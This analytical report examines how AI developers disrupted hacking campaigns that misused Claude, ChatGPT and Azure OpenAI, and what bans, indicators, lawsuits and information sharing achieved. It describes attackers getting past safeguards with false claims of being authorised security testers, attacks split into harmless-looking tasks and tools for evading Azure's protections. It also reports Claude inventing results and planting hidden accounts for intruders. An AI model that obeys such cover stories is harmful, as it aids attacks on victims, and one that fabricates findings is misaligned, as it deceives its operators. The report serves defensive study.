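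The ban took away an assistant that could do much of a team's work, which should have slowed the criminal's next break-in. It did much less for existing victims, who faced ransom deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and whose data the criminal could still publish or sell without Claude. The criminal had also written a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, including a false claim to be an authorised security tester, and could give that file to another coding agent. Anthropic does not say whether any victim paid or whether the attacks stopped.

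### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered the largely autonomous campaign mentioned earlier, in which a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators pretended to work for security firms and split the attacks into tasks that looked harmless, but Anthropic eventually detected them because their activity was sustained. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it found them. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

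Attacks this fast could be repeated many times in ten days. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the system behind it, and another two to six hours to copy and sort a database. People spent less than half an hour reviewing the results. Even at the slower pace, an account that stayed open for all ten days could have gone through both steps 24 times. Anthropic does not say how many intrusions, if any, took place during its investigation.

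The group also prepared for others to continue its work. Claude created a hidden user account in one victim's system and kept detailed records of passwords and networks, which made it easy for new operators to take over. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed lasting access to additional teams. Those teams may never have used Claude, in which case the bans did not affect them. Some of the intrusions had succeeded, so heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* overstates the outcome when it reports that, by Anthropic's account, the attack was ultimately prevented.

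The bans removed most of the campaign's labour, since Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. If the same people had taken over the AI's share and worked no faster than before, the campaign would have run at 10–20% of its former pace. However, a state-backed group could assign more people or use another model.

### Was the November 2025 report reliable?

Security specialists criticised Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 as soon as it appeared. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to recognise an attacker, and that the techniques it described were all off-the-shelf. Without such traces, other organisations could not search their own records for the group, and outsiders had little to check. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value",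 and heise online reported that another researcher, Daniel Card, called it a marketing stunt. Anthropic did have a commercial interest in the story, which presented Claude as a capable hacker and ended by advising security teams to use AI for defence.

The dispute over techniques is easier to settle, because Anthropic itself had said that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. The company considered the way an agent combined those tools to be new. Beaumont's point is still useful to defenders, who can detect the individual steps with products they already have, provided they react quickly enough. The use of common tools also explains why Anthropic had few distinctive file fingerprints to publish, but not why it published no server addresses.

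Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* covered the disagreement over how autonomous the campaign was. The campaign looks much more autonomous if one counts actions rather than decisions. Anthropic based its estimate of 80–90% on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which is a count of actions. People still chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and decided what to steal, which Anthropic puts at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

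A high rate of requests shows that software was driving the work, but it doesn't measure the quality of that work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic's public summary at first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

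SC Media defended the report, arguing that its technical details were useful for planning defences and that independent confirmation takes time. Victims may have to finish their own investigations before they speak, and governments coordinate before they blame another state. That was a fair reply in November 2025, but it weakens the longer confirmation takes.

Anthropic published more about the group in June 2026. Guru and colleagues matched the group's behaviour to 13 of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and described its set-up, in which Claude Code ran on a version of Linux made for security testing and controlled the open-source tools directly. They also wrote that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. These details help defenders prepare for similar attacks, but an organisation can't tell from a list of techniques whether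 this group has been in its network. MITRE has since added the campaign to the catalogue, in *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. The entry cites Anthropic's report as its evidence, so it is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic met its critics' main demand in several later cases by publishing indicators, but it did not do so for GTG-1002. The company's word is still the only evidence for the number of victims and the timing of the bans in that case. Anthropic also admitted that attackers had fooled Claude with a simple cover story, that intrusions had succeeded and that Claude had invented results, embarrassing details that a pure advertisement would probably have left out.

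### Malware that agents kept rebuilding

The Russian-linked espionage operation GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting that connects the operation to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. Anthropic does not say when the operation began, when any ban took effect or how it noticed the misuse. It says only that, between December 2025 and August 2026, it disrupted all the cases in its 2026 report.

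By then the operation had copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and taken the software development kit for a drone's vision system, which it spent several days analysing. It had also obtained mail records from at least eight organisations through a separate campaign against cloud accounts, and taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. Victims can change stolen passwords, but the exposure of identity records and technical knowledge is hard to reverse.

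The group also had many ways to keep its access to victims' systems and accounts. It registered its own devices in victims' cloud systems and linked its own browsers to their WhatsApp accounts, which let it read their conversations unnoticed. It changed settings at three or more companies that run hotel Wi-Fi so that guests' traffic went to its servers. Some of its malware blocked updates to security software. All of this could keep working after the ban until the victims found and removed it.

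The ban did interrupt the automatic rebuilding of detected malware, described earlier. Changing a program so that security products no longer recognise it normally takes skilled work. Anthropic argues that automating this work shifts the burden to defenders, because an attacker may be able to get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them. Without the model, each new detection delays the attacker again, at least until a person or another model takes over the work. But the last version the agents finished before the ban may have remained undetected for some time.

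The operation also ran scheduled jobs that renewed stolen login tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. The ban would have stopped these jobs if they called Claude each time they ran, but they could have continued if they were ordinary scripts. Anthropic does not say which they were.

### A private stock of exploits

Two members of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, were computing undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic reports that the group took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. The operators did hands-on work only against victims in China, so their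 automated workflows presumably carried out the foreign thefts.

Those workflows also searched for new flaws around the clock. Agents took apart the software inside network devices, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's lab. Working exploits went into a private collection. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Another line of research found several flaws in a major security product, and the group confirmed them in its lab.

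A ban should stop agents like these at their next request, even while their owners are asleep. At the rate of that one workflow, banning the group a month earlier would have left it with about a dozen fewer possible flaws to try. A ban should also stop a fleet of 13 agents that collected public military and government documents on a schedule, if they ran on Claude.

The exploits already in the collection, however, keep working until vendors fix the flaws and customers install the fixes, and Anthropic does not say whether this has happened. The campaign records that the group saved between sessions could also help a different model resume the work. As with GTG-20006, Anthropic does not give the dates of the misuse and the bans or say how it discovered the group. It says it has added monitoring to find and ban related activity.

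### Phishing emails written with ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose Chinese-speaking users wrote phishing emails and worked on malware. Their activity overlapped with that of a group two security companies were already tracking, which Proofpoint calls UNK_DropPitch and Volexity calls UTA0388. Outsiders had therefore documented this campaign much better than the other four campaigns.

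Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* dates the group's first phishing emails to April 2025. The attackers posed as an investment firm and wrote to analysts who covered Taiwan's semiconductor industry at large banks. Volexity identified five versions of the group's backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. These versions first appeared between April and September, according to The Hacker News (2025). The campaign had been running for about half a year when OpenAI announced the ban. OpenAI does not say when the group started using ChatGPT, when it closed the accounts or how it found them. Proofpoint had already published its research, which may have helped OpenAI find the accounts.

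ChatGPT played a modest part in this campaign. OpenAI concluded that the group mainly wanted to do familiar work a little faster, such as fixing code and writing emails with fewer language errors, and found no new offensive abilities. The emails still contained mistakes, such as implausible contact details in the signatures. Proofpoint noticed typing errors in the commands sent to infected computers, which suggests that people were entering them by hand. That part of the attack did not need ChatGPT, so the ban would not have interrupted it.

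Once on a victim's machine, the malware ran without ChatGPT. One version used the Windows task scheduler to start itself every five minutes. If a target seemed interesting, the attackers also installed a legitimate remote-management program. OpenAI names no victims, and Proofpoint does not say how many computers the group infected.

The ban may have had more effect on the emails. Volexity judged with medium confidence that the group had used automation to write and send some of them with little or no human checking. If that automation relied on ChatGPT, the ban would have broken it, but the group was already exploring whether DeepSeek could automate its phishing. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead. CyCraft's *Attacking Asia with AI* later described the group as a continuously evolving threat, but it mostly covers activity Volexity had already documented, so it is weak evidence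 that the attacks continued after the ban.

### What a ban can undo

A ban ends the model's help with a campaign and stops any unfinished work that depends on it, but other people have to deal with the stolen data, working passwords, backdoors and finished tools the attacker already has. Victims can remove backdoors and cancel passwords, and software makers can fix flaws, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of stolen data.

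A break-in can be hard to clean up even when the victim knows about it. The ShinyHunters affiliates created new keys and login sessions inside victims' systems so that changing passwords wouldn't lock them out. The hacktivist who worked entirely on stolen keys tampered with one victim's backups, and Anthropic warns that restoring them would have brought the infection back.

Anthropic banned a seller based in Britain who had used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The ban made it harder for the seller to improve the ransomware, but did not disable any copies already sold.

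A rough formula shows what determines a ban's value to future victims:

victims spared = v × (1 − s) × R

Here v is the number of victims per day while the attacker has the model, and s is the share of that pace the attacker can maintain without it. R is the number of days until the attacker finds an equally useful model or the campaign ends, whichever comes first.

GTG-2002 reached about 17 organisations in 30 days, so v is roughly 0.57. If the criminal could work at a fifth of that pace alone, a week without a comparable model would spare about three organisations, and a month would spare about 14. If the criminal found a replacement within a day, the ban would probably spare none. For the ChatGPT phishing group, s was closer to 1, because the group could do most of its work without the model.

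Banning accounts before they are misused may not stop a campaign. In October 2024, a North Korean group that infects software developers through fake job offers opened four Claude accounts. Automated checks closed two immediately, and the group abandoned the others without having sent any prompts. Its wider campaign still went on to compromise more than 140 victims, according to outside research that Anthropic cites. Claude might have helped the group reach more victims, but it could operate without Claude.

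### Why fast attacks leave little to prevent

A ban can prevent only what the attacker has not yet done. The table shows how much of each of four campaigns would have remained if a developer had closed every account a given time after the misuse began, assuming that the harm builds up evenly.

| Campaign | Length | Left after 2 hours | Left after 1 day | Left after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
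| Takeover of one victim's cloud systems | 3 hours | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Theft of login tokens from over 40 organisations | 34 hours | 94% | 29% | 0% |
| GTG-2002's known month of extortion | 30 days | Over 99% | 97% | 67% |
| Espionage against Vietnam | 9 months | Over 99% | Over 99% | 96% |

The last row describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who, according to Anthropic, used Claude for nine months and appears to have compromised major Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Human investigators could have prevented much of this campaign even if they took several days, but only an automatic block can reliably stop a takeover that lasts three hours.

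Harm doesn't build up evenly, and this matters most for spying. The first copy of a mailbox may contain years of emails, while later copies add only new ones. A ban in the second week of a nine-month operation could therefore come after the most valuable theft, even with 96% of the time remaining.

Agents also shorten campaigns by attacking many targets at once. Suppose a group has 30 targets and needs ten hours for each. If it attacks them one after another, the campaign takes twelve and a half days, and a ban after two days spares at least 25 of them. If its agents attack all 30 in parallel, they finish in ten hours, before the ban takes effect.

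In another case from 2025, malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic took this as a possible sign that the attacker was already using it. Closing the account that same day would have stopped the attacker from improving the malware with Claude, but not from using the code they already had.

### Banning at once or watching for longer

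While an attacker's account stays open, investigators may see whom the attacker plans to steal from next, which passwords still work and where the stolen data goes. After a ban, they have only the stored conversations and whatever outsiders tell them. OpenAI, for example, could not see whether the phishing group went on to use DeepSeek.

During the GTG-1002 investigation, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them. This stopped those accounts from doing further damage but risked warning the group while investigators were still looking for the rest. The North Korean group's reaction in 2024 shows that attackers notice when they lose accounts. The accounts that group lost had not yet done anything, so Anthropic had little to learn from them. If attackers reacted the same way in the middle of an espionage campaign, they could move to new accounts elsewhere and investigators could lose track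 of them.

In the Vietnamese case, Anthropic says that it analysed the activity extensively, added monitoring and shared intelligence with authorities. It does not mention a ban, but that may only be because its description of the case is short, so the omission is not evidence that the company deliberately let the attacker continue.

Waiting is a particular problem for an AI developer, because its own model does the attacker's work in the meantime. At GTG-2002's pace, the attacker would have reached about six more organisations during ten more days of watching. At GTG-1002's slower pace for copying databases, a single account could have copied four in a day. The delay would be justified only if investigators learned something that protected more people than the attacker reached while they watched.

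Developers are least likely to gain from watching an attacker before banning the account when the attacker is a lone criminal who depends on the model, since a quick ban slows that person down a lot. The case for watching is stronger with a spy agency that can easily switch models. Banning the agency spares few victims, while a list of the systems where it has hidden access could help everyone it has already broken into. Stored records reduce the conflict, because a developer can ban the account at once and still study what the attacker did before. The companies do not explain in these reports how they decide between watching an account and banning it at once.

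### The five cases compared

None of the companies' reports cover what the attackers did after they were banned, so the last two columns are inferred from how each group used the model and what it already had.

| Case | Start of misuse | How the company noticed | Time to ban | Harm already done | What the ban stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, extortion | Not stated | Ad hoc threat hunting | Not stated | Data theft and ransom demands, at least 17 organisations potentially affected | Claude's help with new break-ins, data analysis and ransom notes | Extortion with stolen data, use of stolen passwords |
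| GTG-1002, Chinese state-linked espionage | Not stated, detected in mid-September 2025 | Sustained activity triggered detection | Bans over ten days after detection | About 30 targets, a handful of confirmed intrusions | Most of the hands-on work through Claude | Hidden accounts, access passed to other teams |
| GTG-20006, Russian-linked espionage | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | More than 20 targets, stolen mail, drone technology and identity records | Claude's rebuilding of detected malware and help with phishing | Installed malware, registered devices, perhaps scheduled theft |
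| GTG-10007, Changsha group | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About 50 targets, stolen student and citizen records, new exploits | Claude's search for new flaws and its automated scouting | Use of the private exploits and saved passwords |
| OpenAI phishing case | Not stated, related phishing dates from April 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Phishing in several languages and infected computers, number unknown | ChatGPT's help with emails and code | Existing backdoors, manual attacks, phishing with other models |

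## Warning victims, sharing evidence and going to court

A banned attacker still has any stolen data, passwords and hidden access. The AI developer can do little about these itself, but it can give its evidence to people who can act.

| Step | Who carries it out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning a victim | The developer, police or a national cyber agency | The victim's identity, a contact who will believe the warning, and details to act on |
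| Publishing indicators of compromise | The developer or a security company | Traces that point to the attacker and not to a bystander |
| Alerting other AI developers | The developer | A trusted channel, and details they can match to their own accounts |
| Taking down a server or domain | The hosting company or domain registry | Proof of abuse or a court order |
| Suing | A company the attacker has harmed | A legal claim and a court with power over the defendants or their equipment |
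| Prosecuting | Police and prosecutors | Evidence of a crime and a suspect they can reach |

### What an AI developer can see

A security company usually learns of an attack by finding a malicious file or suspicious connection on the victim's side, then works backwards to the people responsible. An AI developer may see target lists, draft phishing emails and half-finished malware before the attacker has used any of them.

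Anthropic says it may see covert propaganda campaigns while their operators are building them, but can't see them once they go live. With hacking, the developer can sometimes follow an attack in progress, because it receives the results of the commands that an agent runs inside a victim's network. It can't follow the attack when the attacker works by hand or with another model.

Microsoft and Anthropic had different evidence about the Russian-linked group that tampered with hotel Wi-Fi. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers published a report on the group's method of delivering malware, which they called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic, whose model the group had used, could describe how the group chose its victims. Its operators combined guest records from hotel systems with data from guests' devices to pick out people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers.

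A developer's records can also mislead, because they include attackers' own claims of success. ShinyHunters affiliates who broke into an energy company claimed that they could remotely control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as a claim, and the energy company is much better placed to check it.

### Reaching victims in time

The owner of a stolen API key is the easiest victim to warn because they are already the developer's customer. Other victims may never have dealt with the company and could mistake an unexpected message for phishing. They may be more likely to trust a national cyber agency or their own security supplier. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026), Anthropic now has closer ties with such suppliers through a programme that combines its models, engineers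 and threat research with security companies' expertise to protect critical infrastructure.

One break-in can also have many victims. A ShinyHunters affiliate breached a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. In another case, the attacker took data from thousands of a provider's customers. The AI developer may recognise only the provider, which then has to warn its customers.

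The hacktivist who attacked European political parties created a similar problem for individuals. Anthropic found that this person had built a search service on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who runs a site. Visitors could search its tens of millions of records by name for people linked to a political movement. Warning the parties would not by itself have warned the people listed.

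Warnings need to be specific. Victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates needed to know which keys, sessions and devices to revoke, because advice to change passwords would not have been enough. Such a warning can help even after the theft, because a stolen login token works until it expires or someone revokes it.

Among the hacking cases in its 2026 report, Anthropic mentions contact with victims only in the ShinyHunters case. It says it worked with the victims, authorities and industry partners to deal with the threat. For the other cases, it says only that it shared intelligence with authorities and partners where appropriate. It doesn't say how many victims received a warning or whether any warning arrived before the theft. To judge whether warnings came in time, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic identified each victim, when the victim heard about it and when the attackers took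 the data.

### How long indicators stay useful

In the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic published the attackers' network addresses, the places they sent stolen data and the identifiers of their Telegram groups. Defenders can use such details to block an attacker or to search old records for a break-in they missed.

Blocking a server's address works only while the attacker still uses that server. Suppose an attacker keeps each server for ten days. Defenders who receive and block its address after four days get six days of protection. If the attacker changes servers every three days instead, the address arrives too late to block anything.

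The Russian-linked group used disposable servers and constantly rebuilt its malware, so the traces that could identify its attacks quickly became outdated. A file fingerprint can't identify the next version of the malware, because even a small change to the file produces a different fingerprint. Some of the traces that Anthropic published in September 2026 could have been about nine months old. Partners may have received them earlier, but Anthropic gives no dates for its private sharing. Old traces can still reveal a past break-in if the victim has kept records from that time.

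Descriptions of attackers' methods stay useful for longer than details of their malware and servers. None of the hacking operations in the report depended on a completely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and devices whose owners had not installed security updates. A company that watches for unfamiliar devices joining its cloud accounts can catch an attacker who uses new malware and a new server.

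Network addresses can also point to the wrong people. GTG-50020, the group that attacked AI companies, sent some of its traffic through residential proxies, which use ordinary households' internet connections. A company that blocks such an address may shut out an innocent customer while the attacker moves to another address.

### What attackers learn from publication

OpenAI says it publishes its cases to help the industry and wider society identify and avoid such threats. But attackers can read the same reports and learn which methods worked for others and how those others were detected. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has experts review everything it publishes on AI and hacking. Its web page *AI-Cyber Workstream* says that such publications can create significant security risks.

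A developer can reduce this risk by giving technical details privately to organisations that can use them and publishing a more general account. But critics may then complain, as they did about Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign, that the account gives outsiders no traces to check or search for. Developers therefore have the strongest case for publishing server addresses and file fingerprints, since other attackers can learn very little from them, and the weakest case for publishing a detailed description of a successful workflow.

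### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that used stolen keys to resell access to AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. The network also supplied tools for getting around the safeguards. Its customers mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities who had not consented. The case therefore involves breaking into AI services rather than using them to hack others.

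Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*. In December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation. Microsoft also had a repository of the group's code taken offline.

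Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) relies on laws against computer intrusion, getting around technical protections, trademark abuse and racketeering. It asks for damages and court orders. Most of the defendants appeared to live abroad, so Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia could hear the case. It pointed out that the registries that manage .org and .net addresses, both of which the group had used, are based in the state. Their location also matters in practice, because a US court can order an American registry to hand over even a web address whose owner lives in Iran.

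The lawsuit also helped Microsoft find out who was involved. In February 2025 it named four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that Yadegarnia controlled stolen keys and one of the group's main tools, and that the other three had software that used stolen keys to pass requests to AI services. Yuen's version was for Google's cloud, while the versions linked to Krysiak and Tấn worked with several companies' models. If the allegations are true, blocking the group's keys at Microsoft alone would have left much of the business running.

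Microsoft also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the Illinois suspect but can sue again later. It said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members of the group reacted to the seizure and the court papers by speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, and that some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers, blaming one another. Microsoft considers this evidence of a strong deterrent effect. The reactions show that members feared being identified, but they could still have carried on under new names.

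Microsoft's announcement reports no arrests, damages or final judgment. In an earlier hacking case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two unidentified defendants. A default judgment lets a company win when the other side never responds. It can give the company lasting control of web addresses, but it is hard to collect money from unidentified people.

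The case against Storm-2139 is still the clearest example of a lawsuit over stolen access to AI. The accounts of hacking campaigns in Anthropic's 2026 report mention no lawsuits, arrests or server seizures. Prosecutions may become more common, because an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

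### Sharing among AI developers

The attacker GTG-50020 stole one vendor's keys to several companies' models at once. Each company could see only what the attacker did with its own key. The first company to notice could have told the others which vendor's keys had been stolen, so that they could revoke that vendor's keys too. Anthropic doesn't say whether any company did so.

The Frontier Model Forum's members have had an agreement for sharing such information since March 2025. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed the members in testimony to the US Congress as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the agreement covers threats, worrying new capabilities, and weaknesses such as jailbreaks. It defines threats as attempts to access or manipulate the models without authorisation. Information about these threats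 can include the attackers' identities and indicators of compromise.

Stolen keys clearly fit that definition, but a criminal who pays for an account and asks only for help the rules allow may not. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) called the agreement narrowly scoped, but Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says the sharing includes information on advanced cyber threats, so members may interpret the agreement more broadly.

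The agreement is voluntary and doesn't include the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. A warning to those companies would help only against attackers who use their online services, not those who run downloaded copies.

### What goes to governments

The June 2026 order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury Department. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, its tasks are to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm they are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the fixes. The White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. In August, the Treasury and the US cyber defence agency, CISA, added a reporting tool that identifies duplicates (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

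The clearinghouse would be a good place to report the flaws that the Changsha group found in security products, because the makers need to know what to repair. It is not designed for lists of banned accounts or stolen passwords. It mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the government had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, and a central list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a thief. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

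Anthropic promised to take part when the government lifted its controls on Fable 5. It also promised to tell officials about significant patterns of misuse and to give them its threat reports before publication. Early access gives officials a chance to warn victims before attackers read the report and change their methods. But these promises are to the US government, while the Russian-linked group and the hacktivist mainly attacked European targets. Those victims depend on US officials passing the information on, or on Anthropic contacting European authorities itself.

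These arrangements are all voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order encourages developers to work with the government but doesn't require it. EU law does require some reporting. Under its data protection rules, an organisation that loses personal data must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. This duty doesn't extend to the company whose model the thief used. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but those reports don't necessarily reach the victims.

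The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against treating incident reporting and information sharing as the same thing. Reports to regulators usually go in one direction after an incident and help with oversight. Defenders need information they can act on while an attack is under way, so a system designed for one purpose may serve the other badly.

### Turning a case into new detection rules

A developer can also use a case to improve its own safeguards without relying on anyone else. Investigators can add the attacker's conversations to a classifier's training data, or write a rule that looks for the same behaviour in other accounts. After removing an account that produced Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic, Anthropic built automated detectors based on the account's behaviour. That investigation began with a tip from outside researchers, so developers can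 also benefit when others share evidence with them.

Anthropic's report lists "skills", reusable sets of instructions that hackers had developed for their AI workflows. If the same text appears in a new account, it may connect that account to an old case even when the email address, payment card and network address have all changed. Attackers can have a model reword the instructions, so the developer also needs to recognise them by what they tell an AI agent to do.

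Some of these clues are common to many groups. GTG-50020 and the hacktivist GTG-50029 had no known connection, but both used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI. A rule that detects one of these frameworks could find several groups, including some the developer has never investigated. It would also flag penetration testers who use the same software, so a match alone would not justify a ban.
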